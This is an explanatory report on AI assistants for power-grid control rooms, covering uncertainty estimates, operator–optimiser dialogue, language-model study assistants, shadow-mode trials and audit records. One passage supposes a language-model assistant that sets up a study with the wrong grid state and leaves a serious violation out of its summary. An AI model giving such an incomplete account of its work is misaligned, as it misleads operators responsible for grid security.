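Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate. AI4REALNET has worked on it, according to CORDIS. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the common "split" version, in which developers keep some cases out of training.

Suppose they compare 99 such predictions of line loading with the measured values and sort the errors by size. For a 90 percent guarantee, they take the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. If that error is 6 percentage points, a prediction of 92 percent becomes a range of 86 to 98 percent. Such ranges will contain the true loading at least 90 percent of the time even if the model is poor, but a poor model's ranges will be wider.

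The guarantee is an average over cases, as *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. The range could meet the 90 percent target by being right 94 percent of the time on ordinary days and only about half the time on the one day in ten that is stormy, when operators probably need it most.

It also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. That assumption fails if an operator splits a busbar that was never split in the 99 cases. The past errors are then little help in predicting the next one, but the screen would still show a range labelled 90 percent.

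*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested conformal ranges under changed conditions, though not on power grids. In nearly all cases, the ranges contained the true value less often than the 90 percent target, even with a variant designed to tolerate some change. Developers can correct for a change by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that they need to know how the conditions have changed. This correction doesn't work for a grid topology with no similar past cases. An assistant would therefore need a separate check for unfamiliar states before it showed a conformal range.

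### Would operators use the warnings?

All the grid studies above tested warnings in simulation, without operators. CORDIS's summary of AI4REALNET's work up to September 2025 reports no results from operators either.

Operators may also need help interpreting uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns gas leaks, recommends involving operators in development from the start. Where that isn't practical, it recommends training them or flagging unreliable estimates. Operators can read a flag faster than a range, which matters during an overload, but a flag doesn't show whether the weather or an unfamiliar grid made the estimate unreliable.

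The same paper advises operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high and trigger a safety barrier rather than wait. Grid operators often have no such safe default. Disconnecting customers is itself a failure, and returning to the usual topology may bring back the overload the assistant was meant to relieve. A 35-minute warning is therefore useful only if the operator can find a remedy without the assistant in that time.

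## Should an assistant only recommend, or work through the problem with the operator?

Working through a problem with the assistant probably suits congestion expected hours ahead, but an overload in progress leaves the operator time for little more than one quick search. This judgement is based on designs and a few technical tests, because a brief literature search found no trial in which grid operators used both kinds of assistant.

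TenneT's GridOptions only presents plans, so an operator with a different idea has to study that idea separately. A two-way assistant would let the operator rule out a substation, fix part of a plan or ask for another search, and would then propose new plans.

### What AI4REALNET is building

Much of the European work on such assistants comes from AI4REALNET, a project that started in October 2023 with a budget of about €4 million. INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, coordinates it, and the partners include RTE, TenneT and several universities. CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations* lists six use cases across three industries.

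Two of the cases described in Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* concern electricity. In the first, an assistant helps operators find and manage congestion on the transmission grid. The second moves the assistant from simulation to real operation, where it must alert the operator when poor data prevent it from working fully on its own.

The project distinguishes three levels of control. Under full human control, the assistant might propose splitting a busbar, and the operator decides whether to order it. When people and AI learn together, the operator might reject the split because a crew is working at the substation, and the assistant would take that into account next time. The operator might also learn from the assistant that a different split works. Under full AI control, which goes beyond decision support, the software orders the split and a person supervises.

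In the project's framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues give the operator and the AI the same information about the grid and connect them through a shared interface. The AI should help the operator better understand the grid, the AI's limits, the operator's own strengths and weaknesses, and how coworkers' decisions affect one another. The operator's feedback should improve the AI.

### Tasks instead of alarms

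The shared interface follows an idea called hypervision, which Marot and colleagues at RTE set out in 2020. In a conventional control room, each application shows its own data and alarms, and operators have to connect them. The RTE researchers consider this manageable with up to about ten applications.

Hypervision would organise the information into tasks on a single interface. The task for an expected overload would show its priority, the time left, related events, the people involved and the possible remedies with their expected effects. Operators could add, reorder or pause tasks.

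In the RTE paper's example, an operator starts monitoring two areas at 7:00. A failure in area 1 around 9:00 would cause overloads, but three remedies would still be available afterwards. A failure in area 2 around 8:30 has only one remedy, which has to be in place beforehand, so the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. A task list can show which decision is due first, even when an alarm list might show two similar warnings.

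The operator may also know about something missing from the simulation, such as a new outage in area 2. Marot and colleagues therefore want communication in both directions. The assistant could ask what the operator is trying to do, and the operator could correct the assistant's information about the grid.

### Which results has the project measured?

AI4REALNET has released its software as the open-source platform AINETUS. Bessa describes three main parts. InteractiveAI is the operator's screen, which shows a view of the grid, a timeline, notifications about risks and suggestions that the operator can adopt. Grid2Op simulates the grid. The assistant contains switching agents, a fast power-flow solver, and functions that estimate uncertainty and predict the agents' failures.

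LF Energy, which hosts AINETUS, lists it at the "sandbox" stage. The platform currently focuses on congestion, and voltage control and alarm management are planned for later.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The project's agents can manage congestion | Measured in simulation, where an agent trained to imitate good switching outperformed several reinforcement-learning agents |
| Software can predict when an agent will fail | Measured in simulation |
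| The interface reduces operators' mental load | Design aim |
| Operators can judge the recommendations with confidence | Design aim |
| The parts fit into existing control-room systems | Design aim, with a combined installation at RTE planned for April 2026 |

The project has a protocol for measuring workload and trust through InteractiveAI, but a brief search found no results from grid operators. In CORDIS's list of the project's publications, the only title that describes a study of grid users is the GridOptions evaluation, which tested TenneT's own tool. LF Energy's (2026) announcement of a talk on AINETUS that September described the components but mentioned no trial. The project runs until March 2027, so results may still come.

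### Three ways to steer a search

Koster and colleagues worked out how TenneT's operators could steer a future version of GridOptions. They wrote a sequence of steps for each of three timeframes, with longer exchanges between the operator and the tool when there is less time pressure.

#### Real time: one narrow search

An unplanned outage causes a severe limit violation, and the assistant alerts the operator. The operator looks at the existing plans, then requests a new search based on the latest data, limited to one region and less than five minutes to keep it fast. The search looks for plans that would also withstand a second failure, presumably because one element is already out of service. The operator chooses one of the results.

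Here the operator mainly tells the software where not to search. There is only one request, although the researchers allow for quick repeats if the situation permits.

#### Intraday: a plan in stages

The assistant shows that congestion is likely later in the day. The operator reviews its plans and notices that most of the effective ones arrange one substation the same way. The operator keeps that arrangement and asks for the best change at a second substation. Some congestion remains, so the operator keeps both changes and asks for a third step.

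The result is a set of actions that the operator can take one after another. If the overload turns out to be mild, the first step may be enough. The assistant keeps testing the steps against new forecasts and alerts the operator when the steps are no longer enough.

#### Day-ahead: several possible tomorrows

The assistant presents four forecasts, which all show congestion but differ in its location and severity. The operator picks two that matter, requests plans for each, and then has the assistant test each plan against the other forecast.

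Suppose the two forecasts differ in wind and sunshine, and the tests give these values for the highest loading after any single failure:

| Plan | Windy forecast | Sunny forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Split North (best for wind) | 92% | 106% |
| Split South (best for sun) | 109% | 90% |
| Split both | 96% | 95% |

Each specialised plan fails if the other forecast comes true. Splitting both substations is never the best choice, but it keeps the grid within its limits either way. In Koster and colleagues' sequence, the operator also finds a plan that covers both forecasts, then waits and monitors it because there is still time.

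### Who has judged this design?

Koster turned the three sequences into a mock-up and presented it to two experts in separate 60-minute online sessions. One was a TenneT researcher who knows the control room, and the other was the lead engineer of the optimisation tool. Koster walked them through storyboards and explained the reasons for each feature.

The engineer and the researcher both thought the design was feasible, and the engineer compared following a plan over time to watching a rain radar. But the engineer questioned how much control operators needed, and said the optimiser should ideally do "a perfect job" alone once it had the right constraints. The researcher found the panel for managing searches confusing and not directly relevant to decisions. That panel exists because a two-way assistant produces many searches, so he was partly objecting to the extra work that dialogue creates.

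These sessions are weak evidence that operators would benefit, since no operators took part and a mock-up can't be used to time a real exchange. Koster argues that a study with operators would have been less meaningful so early, because the tools they would use did not exist yet. That is a fair reason not to measure performance, but operators could still have told him whether they wanted to steer the searches.

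### Editing a plan and optimising again

Gardner and colleagues built a working prototype of a similar exchange. The user reviews the optimiser's topology for each hour and can confirm it, edit it, add a switching action or forbid one. Before the next run, the user sets each hour to "static" (the topology must stay the same), "selective" (the optimiser can choose from a shortlist) or "full" (it can use every available topology). The optimiser reuses most of its earlier calculations, which shortens repeat runs.

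They tried it on 12 hours of simulated operation on a 120-bus test grid, modelled on the German transmission grid expected in 2037. The first plan improved the optimiser's score by 47.3 percent compared with no switching. That score combines the cost of remedial actions with an extra penalty for curtailing renewable power. But the plan changed the grid's topology nine times and needed 76 switching actions, which the researchers did not expect operators to accept.

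From the sixth hour on, the plan kept alternating between two topologies. The user suspected they were about equally good and tested this by holding each for the whole period. The score worsened by at most 0.5 percent, so the user kept the better one. The user also simplified the earlier hours and edited one substation so that it no longer needed to change. The final plan changed topology only once, with 10 switching actions, and its score was 0.2 percent worse than the first plan's.

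This is a good example of what a person can add. The optimiser had not originally considered the final plan, because the plan contained a topology that the user had created by editing.

The improvement may not have required a conversation. Much of it came from no longer switching back and forth, and an optimiser can penalise switching from the start, as TenneT's does. But a simple rule may not fully replace a person's judgement. Preuschoff and colleagues tested an optimiser with a minimum-time rule, and German planners did better.

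Gardner and colleagues report no operators among the users and don't say how long the editing took. The prototype doesn't yet show loadings after the worst failure or short-circuit currents, so an operator would have to check both elsewhere before ordering the plan carried out.

### Asking a language model to run the study

A language model could make such exchanges easier, because the operator could type a request instead of setting up a study. The model turns the request into commands for a conventional grid solver, which calculates the power flows, and then summarises the results.

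*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind that RTE is developing. The assistant gives a language model access to 34 functions for RTE's open-source simulation software, such as loading a grid, changing it and running a contingency analysis. A user might ask what happens if a certain line is disconnected. One agent proposes a plan for the study, the user approves it, and other agents carry it out. The software keeps the modified grid between requests, so the user can ask a follow-up question without starting again.

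In preliminary tests on standard test grids and full-size RTE grids, the assistant completed a multi-step contingency analysis. Picault and Goubet give no success rate, but they plan to measure performance and then have early users at RTE try the assistant. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) describes a larger technical test of another assistant, with 480 simulations on grids of 100 to 100,000 buses. The largest grids in earlier published work had about 100 to 200 buses.

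The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States, uses language-model agents to review planned outages. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that CAISO receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, the agents analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, and the reviewers make the final decisions. Staff can also ask a chatbot about operating procedures and get answers with citations.

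Khuhro works for the software's supplier, and the article doesn't report how often the agents miss a problem or how many of the 40 hours they save. The reviewers' daily use shows that language models can be part of grid work. But checking outage requests in advance is a different job from finding a remedy for an overload, and a brief search found no published test of operators using a language-model assistant to find such remedies.

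Such an assistant could remove some of the translation that made ACAT, the early contingency recommender, tiresome to use. Khuhro gives the example of asking which outages affect "COI". Grid staff use the term for the California-Oregon Intertie, but a general chatbot might read it as "certificate of insurance".

It also creates a new place for mistakes. Suppose an operator asks whether she can split North at 14:00, and the model sets up the study with every line in service although one is out for maintenance. The solver would correctly solve the study it was given, but the result would not apply to the actual grid. The model could also leave the one serious violation out of its summary. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that merely justify a result from evidence that people can test. For this operator,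 the useful evidence would be the list of elements out of service and the worst loading, taken directly from the solver.

RTE's assistant can also export the whole study as a program for later audit. That would help an engineer reconstruct a mistake, but an operator is unlikely to read code during a shift.

### What could dialogue add?

The clearest benefit of working through the problem together is that the operator can add local knowledge. An operator who knows that a crew is working at the South substation can rule it out and get a usable plan, instead of rejecting one proposal after another. But the assistant has to save that restriction for later shifts. If operators had to re-enter it every shift, a shared database of maintenance work would be better than a conversation.

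Dialogue also gives operators more control, which matters because they remain responsible for the order. But this control is only useful if their changes tend to improve the plan, and nobody has measured that with grid operators.

Operators might also learn more. Marot and colleagues write that control rooms often monitor the consequences of grid actions poorly, so operators get little feedback. An assistant that tracked the results of each plan could show, for example, that splitting North had worked on windy days but not on sunny ones. Operators who propose and test their own ideas would also keep practising how to find a remedy, the skill that a recommender puts most at risk.

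### Time and workload

Every round of dialogue takes time. Suppose the first search takes 15 minutes, which is the target for Elia Group's ToOp, and each repeat search takes eight because the grid data are already loaded. If the operator needs five minutes to study each set of results, one round takes 20 minutes, two take 33 and three take 46.

German planners have about 45 minutes, which would be enough for two rounds, while Belgian operators have under 30 minutes and would have time for one. When a line is already loaded to 120 percent, even one round would take too long, which is why the real-time search has to be so narrow.

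An exchange with the assistant also competes with telephone calls, alarms and other screens for the operator's attention. Marot and colleagues recommend that in tense situations the assistant start fewer exchanges, keep them short and be easy to dismiss. The operator should therefore be able to get a usable plan without answering any questions.

### Steering towards one's own first idea

When an operator and an assistant work through a problem together, the operator may steer the assistant towards a poor plan. If the operator fixes the arrangement of one of three substations, only 1,024 of the 32,768 possible combinations remain. This makes the search faster, but the assistant can't find the best plan if that plan needs a different arrangement at that substation. It will return the best plan that includes the operator's idea, which may look like confirmation that the idea was good.

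Building a plan one substation at a time carries a similar risk, because some switching actions help only when taken together. An operator who committed to the best single action and then asked for a second would have missed at least 18 of the 107 optimal two-action plans that Donkiewicz and colleagues studied.

The intraday sequence at TenneT partly avoids this, because the operator first sees plans from an unrestricted search and then fixes an arrangement that many of them share. But seeing the assistant's plans first may make it easier to accept them without thinking.

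The operator can reduce both risks by entering an idea first and having the assistant search both with and without it. The screen might then show a highest loading of 97 percent with North fixed and 89 percent without it. The operator could still choose North, perhaps because staff can switch it remotely, but would know how much margin that choice gives up.

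## How does a new tool move from trial to daily use?

A new control-room tool usually runs first on data from past days, then on live data without affecting the grid, and then begins advising operators. Companies that run grids publish a fair amount about the early stages but little about what follows, such as whether operators still use the tool a year later.

### Five stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to agents that learn by trial and error, recommends deploying them in stages. Developers first test the agent on scenarios it has never seen, stress it in a simulator and replay events in a digital twin, a detailed computer copy of the real system. They then run it in shadow mode, where it logs what it would have done while the existing controller stays in charge. After a limited launch with safeguards, they deploy it fully only once they have tested the monitoring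 and the rollback to the old system.

For a tool that advises grid operators, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the company learns | Who must be convinced | What would send the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Whether the advice beats the existing method in simulation | The managers who pay for the project | Missing data, or no gain over the existing method |
| Shadow mode on live data | Whether the tool copes with late or faulty data and finishes in time | The engineers who support the control room | Crashes, late results or advice that breaks a security rule |
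| Advice to a few operators | Whether they understand the advice and can check it in time | Those operators and their shift supervisors | Operators misread the advice or follow planted errors |
| Advice on every shift | Whether the tool still helps at night, in other seasons and with less interested users | All operators, and the managers responsible for grid security | Worse decisions, or more work than the tool saves |
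| Limited automatic action | Whether the software stays within its limits when nobody confirms each step | Senior management and, where the rules require it, the regulator | Any action outside the limits, or a failed handover to the operator |

Good replay results can be misleading, because developers may have adjusted the tool until it did well on the replayed days. The first few users can also give too favourable a picture if they are volunteers who like new software.

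A recommender can succeed without reaching the last stage. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of scheduling software in other industries, separates a tool's maturity (how close it has come to daily operation) from its authority (what it may decide). Operators could use an advisory tool on every shift for 20 years without it gaining any authority. Automatic action can also be limited to a very narrow task, such as ERCOT's automatic corrections to its short-term wind projections.

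Companies can also introduce a tool area by area. TenneT started GridOptions on nine substations. When National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, introduced a new platform for dispatching power plants and batteries, it kept using its older tools in zones that the platform didn't yet cover.

### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode is good at exposing practical faults because the tool must work with live data. A measurement may arrive ten minutes late or a forecast may be missing, whereas in a test on a past day all the data are already in the database.

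A shadow-mode trial can't show what would have happened if operators had followed the tool's advice. Suppose a recommender proposes splitting the South substation at noon and making a second change at 15:00. The operator, who can't see the proposal, splits North instead. The recommender's next proposal then starts from a grid with North split. By evening the log contains the first steps of several plans but no complete plan. Engineers can simulate the rest of the South plan, but if the tool left out a limit on short-circuit current, their simulation may leave it out too.

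A warning can also look like a false alarm in the log when the operator has prevented the overload. If the tool predicts an overload for 14:00 and the operator has already arranged redispatch because of the ordinary forecast, no overload occurs. Someone has to find out why before counting the warning as a mistake.

How often a tool's recommendations match the operators' decisions is a poor measure of its value. If they match 95 percent of the time, the tool adds almost nothing in those cases. Its best recommendations and its worst mistakes are both in the other 5 percent, so engineers have to study those cases one by one.

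Shadow mode also can't show how operators would react to the advice, including whether it would confuse or mislead them, because they don't see it. A company can let operators see the output during the trial, but then the trial may affect operation. For example, an operator who has seen a low reserve figure may hold less reserve that evening. Showing operators the output after their shift would avoid this, but the company wouldn't learn how they use advice under time pressure.

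Some tools suit shadow mode much better than others. A reserve recommendation, for example, is easier to check than a switching plan. If a tool recommends 2,000 MW of reserve and the control room holds 2,400, engineers can check afterwards whether 2,000 would have been enough, because the errors in the wind and demand forecasts would have been the same either way.

### How much can six months show?

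Suppose that a company runs a congestion recommender in shadow mode for six months, and that events occur independently and at a steady rate. The last row of the table is based on the roughly 11-year gap between Alberta's disconnections in 2013 and 2024, and the other frequencies are invented.

| Event | Average frequency | Expected in six months | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion forecast a day ahead | 200 a year | 100 | Practically zero |
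| Sudden outage that overloads a line | 4 a year | 2 | 14% |
| Two outages in one area during a storm | 1 in 2 years | 0.25 | 78% |
| Shortage that forces the company to disconnect customers | 1 in 11 years | 0.05 | 96% |

If the recommender gives bad advice in 10 percent of cases, the trial should reveal about ten errors on ordinary days, but there is an 82 percent chance that it will reveal none during sudden outages. To be 95 percent confident that the recommender gives bad advice in fewer than 10 percent of sudden outages, the company would need to see it give no bad advice in 29 of them in a row, which would take more than seven years at four outages a year.

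Replaying ten years of history would supply about 40 sudden outages, but many would come from a grid with fewer solar parks and different lines. Simulator exercises can supply as many as the company wants, though only of kinds that someone has thought of. A live trial is therefore mainly a test of ordinary operation, and a company that extends it from six months to a year gains little evidence about emergencies. (It does gain the other two seasons, which matters for solar power.)

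A reserve tool again has an advantage, because six months contain about 8,760 half-hour periods. If the company accepts a shortfall in 1 percent of them, about 88 shortfalls should occur, which is enough for a rough check. But they will cluster, because one badly forecast storm can affect a whole day.

### Great Britain's reserve tool

The best-documented rollout is that of Dynamic Reserve Setting, a machine-learning tool for Great Britain's electricity control room. The control room keeps spare generation, called reserve, in case supply or demand differs from the forecast. National Grid ESO used to calculate the basic amounts of reserve twice a year, when the clocks changed, and then add to them for the weather. The new tool predicts how large the forecast errors could be on a particular day and recommends a reserve to match the risk the company is willing to take.

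National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2021) describes a plan for a one-year project with a budget of £400,000. The company could stop the project if it found insurmountable data problems or if the tool failed a comparison with the existing method. To pass, the tool had to match reserves to the company's chosen risk better than the existing method and offer a benefit in cost or risk. The plan gave no numerical pass mark. The company also planned to run both methods side by side to "build trust and understanding" in the control room.

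| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The project starts |
| July 2022 | The model works on past data, but the team has not built the planned dashboard |
| July 2023 | The dashboard is ready, and shadow mode is the next step |
| March 2024 | The project ends |

Cleaning and processing the data caused the first delay. This work took two thirds of the project time and left too little for the dashboard, according to National Grid ESO (2022). The model recommended about as much reserve as the existing method but distributed it better over time. A year later, National Grid ESO (2023) reported that the model needed 380 MW less upward reserve (extra power on standby) and the same amount of downward reserve. The team had meanwhile revised its definition of the errors that reserves must cover, so the two results may not be comparable. The extra work added £417,000 to the cost.

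Operators had insisted on an explanation for each recommendation, so the dashboard shows SHAP values for inputs such as wind and solar forecasts. National Grid ESO's 2022 report describes the operators' feedback on these values as very positive and says that operators cannot work with a "black box". This is rare evidence that grid operators welcome post-hoc attributions. But it comes from the company's own project team, and the report does not give the number of operators or any test of whether the explanations helped anyone catch a bad recommendation.

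In *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*, NESO announced that its new reserve-setting tool would run alongside the existing one for up to a year before daily use. According to the description of NESO's follow-up project, which aims to set reserves by region, the national model "has delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" per period. That suggests the control room adopted it. But the figure is also about the size of the savings estimated before launch, and the description doesn't specify whether anyone measured it in live operation or how often operators changed the recommended amount.

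NESO is planning a similar path for Volta, its programme of AI tools for balancing supply and demand. The roadmap in Ahmadi's *Volta programme* puts control-room shadowing of two tools in the second half of 2026 and of the whole system in 2027. One of the two is a scheduling adviser, meant to help with a 47-step manual process for deciding which power plants to run. Under the success criteria in NESO's *Volta* (2025), a prototype has to use past data to produce recommendations with explanations, and let users adjust the settings. The project also includes a cost-benefit analysis, but the criteria don't require the recommendations to be better than the operators' own schedules, so a prototype could meet them without being useful on shift.

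It helps if the people who test a tool didn't build it. NESO has given the Smith Institute, which built the reserve tool, a separate project to verify and validate work in Volta. The University of Oxford and IBM are building the other tool due for shadowing, which predicts electricity demand.

### California's outage software

Genie is language-model software that helps staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) review planned outages. Its supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), started with several months of meetings with more than 200 CAISO staff, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. OATI then created artificial test cases. In July 2025, grid staff were testing four agents one at a time, including one that picks out keywords and another that finds similar past outages. Testing them separately makes it easier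 to trace a mistake to its source. The goal was to have Genie available in CAISO's outage software by December.

Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, CAISO's chief information officer and a senior adviser, were more cautious than the supplier. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, they wrote that the expected benefits depended on the prototype meeting its performance targets, which they didn't publish. They said its suggestions would remain advisory and any new capability would need testing, review and executive approval. The main measure would be the total time staff spent reviewing outages, but in July CAISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie.

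Khuhro, who works for OATI, reports that reviewers were using the agents' nightly analysis by 2026, so Genie seems to have gone from pilot to daily use in about a year. It is not known whether Genie met its original target. Khuhro reports that review takes 40 hours a day, which is about three and a half minutes per request. Saving one minute on each request would free just under 12 hours a day.

OATI's publicity is less reliable than either account. The company told Government Technology that, to its knowledge, this was the first use of AI to support real grid operations. But ERCOT's operators had relied on machine-learning forecasts for years, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues had already described GridOptions as deployed in a control room.

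### Tools that disappoint

A brief search found no published account of a company withdrawing a machine-learning tool from a grid control room. This is weak evidence that such withdrawals don't happen, since companies have little reason to publicise a failure.

The closest case is the Demand Predictor, which forecasts demand for real-time balancing in Great Britain's control room and may not use machine learning. NESO (2025) admits that the tool has fallen short of the control room's expectations for accuracy, robustness and explainability, and that it needs continuous manual entries from users. Operators have evidently kept it in use by correcting it. Records of how often they opened it would therefore suggest a success that a count of their corrections would not support.

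NESO wants the replacement to need fewer manual corrections, keep working when input data disappear and show which factors influenced each forecast. The developers were comparing 13 types of model in mid-2025. NESO expects the new tool to save about £43 million if it reduces forecast error by 50 MW. This figure appears to be 50 MW multiplied by the number of hours in a year and £100 per megawatt-hour, so it is an assumed benefit, not a trial result.

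Other industries also have few documented successes. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* lists four cases of learning-based scheduling at its highest level of operational maturity and five that had not gone beyond an experiment or testbed.

### What the industry reports about adoption

CIGRE, the association of power-system engineers, set up working group C2.42 in 2022 to study machine learning in grid operation. The group's report, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a survey of 109 people in 26 countries, including 58 from companies that run grids. The group asked them where their organisations used or were considering AI, and what hindered or helped them. It also questioned five grid companies and one vendor, and reviewed research and industry cases.

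It then chose five applications based on their maturity and industry interest: renewable energy forecasting, dynamic security assessment, alarm management and reporting, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. They are not equally mature. ERCOT has used forecasts routinely for years, while AI4REALNET's congestion agents have mostly run in simulation.

The CIGRE survey also took place between late 2022 and early 2023, before pilots such as Genie. It covered organisations' plans, not operators' behaviour on shift, so operators may ignore the AI that their company reported using.

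The group's members know the subject well, but several develop these tools themselves. Antoine Marot of RTE led the group, Ricardo Bessa of AI4REALNET was its secretary, and Sjoerd Kop, who co-wrote the GridOptions design paper, was a member. Their view that AI can help with data overload and excessive manual work is informed opinion. They also warn about over-reliance, citing concerns in finance that people understand the effects of AI-driven decisions less well when there is less human oversight.

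### Keeping operators' confidence after launch

#### Involving operators

Operators are hard to involve in design, even when the company wants them involved. National Grid ESO found that its project team worked office hours, while operators worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings. It solved this by appointing a control engineer as the single go-between. The engineer was on loan to an office team but still worked one shift a week, rotating through all the shifts to collect comments and report back.

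The arrangement is sensible but slow. In a control room with six shift teams, each team would see the engineer about once every six weeks. Operators also disagreed about how the dashboard should present the data, so the developers added many display options. These lessons come from practitioners' experience, and nobody has compared the resulting tool with one built without operators' input.

#### Training and early errors

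Some Nordic operators complained that new tools arrived without a proper introduction. Training before launch could provide one and prepare operators for the tool's first visible mistake, which may otherwise do lasting damage to their trust. In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover after an early failure. If a congestion recommender made three proposals a week and an operator were on shift for one in five of them, the operator would need about 33 weeks to see 20 correct proposals. Students in a two-hour session are a poor model for operators over eight months, but the calculation illustrates how slowly trust can recover when advice is rare.

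The students who had seen a failure checked the software more carefully afterwards, so hiding errors would be a mistake. It seems better to start live use with non-urgent congestion, where operators have time to catch errors. After a real error, the developers could explain the cause, fix it and replay that day with the corrected version. A brief search found no study that followed grid operators' trust through such an error and its repair.

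#### Feedback on rejected advice

An operator who rejects a proposal often knows something that the developers don't. The operator could record the reason in seconds by choosing from a short list ("crew on site", "voltage", "too much switching", "already solved"). If 30 of 40 rejections concerned crews on site, the developers should connect the tool to the maintenance schedule before they spend money on better explanations.

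Operators will probably stop giving reasons if nothing changes as a result. The Nordic operators already complained that bugs took too long to fix. A monthly note listing what the developers changed, and what happened on days when operators rejected the advice, would give them some incentive to continue.

#### Software updates

Operators learn to correct for a tool's usual errors, so even an improvement can cause mistakes. Suppose a forecast has always been about 200 MW too high in strong coastal wind, and operators subtract that amount. If an update removes the bias and nobody tells them, their corrected figure will be 200 MW too low.

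Models that retrain themselves are harder to manage because they can change without an obvious new release. NESO has studied such models for Volta, and its reserve project produced software that detects when the input data or the errors have drifted from what the model learned.

A company could run every new version on the same 200 past cases before release. If the advice improves in 12 cases and gets worse in five, the new version is better on average, but operators should see the five cases where it got worse. After a large change, the tool should probably go back to shadow mode for a while, because the earlier trial tested a different model.

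### Reconstructing a decision

After an incident, investigators will want to know what the tool showed and what the operator did with it. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that AI outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The concern is plausible, but the claim about most utilities is the expert's opinion rather than a survey finding.

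An opinion article in Utility Dive gives an example from computer security. A monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool reduces them to 500. An auditor may ask why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. The same question applies to a grid recommender that reduces thousands of topologies to a few dozen plans, especially if one of the discarded topologies would have prevented an overload.

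A useful record would contain the grid data and forecast as the tool received them, the software version and settings, the advice shown, the time it appeared, and the operator's action. Engineers could then run the same version on the same data and check whether it gives the same advice. A language model may word its answer differently the second time, so the company has to keep the original. Genie's citations also make its answers easier to trace.

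Suppose an operator splits South at 13:00 on a recommender's advice and a line overloads at 14:10. The record shows that the recommender and the operator's own contingency study both used the 10:00 forecast, in which a nearby plant had zero output. The plant's declared output was wrong. Without the record, the operator might get the blame, and colleagues would have good reason to avoid the recommender.

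Record-keeping can also pressure operators into accepting advice they doubt. If they have to justify every rejection but can accept advice with one click, following the tool is easier and still leaves a good record. An operator who fears an investigation may then accept a doubtful proposal at the end of a long shift. The company could reduce that pressure by asking for a brief reason in a random sample of acceptances as well as rejections, and by using the answers to improve the tool rather than grade the operator.
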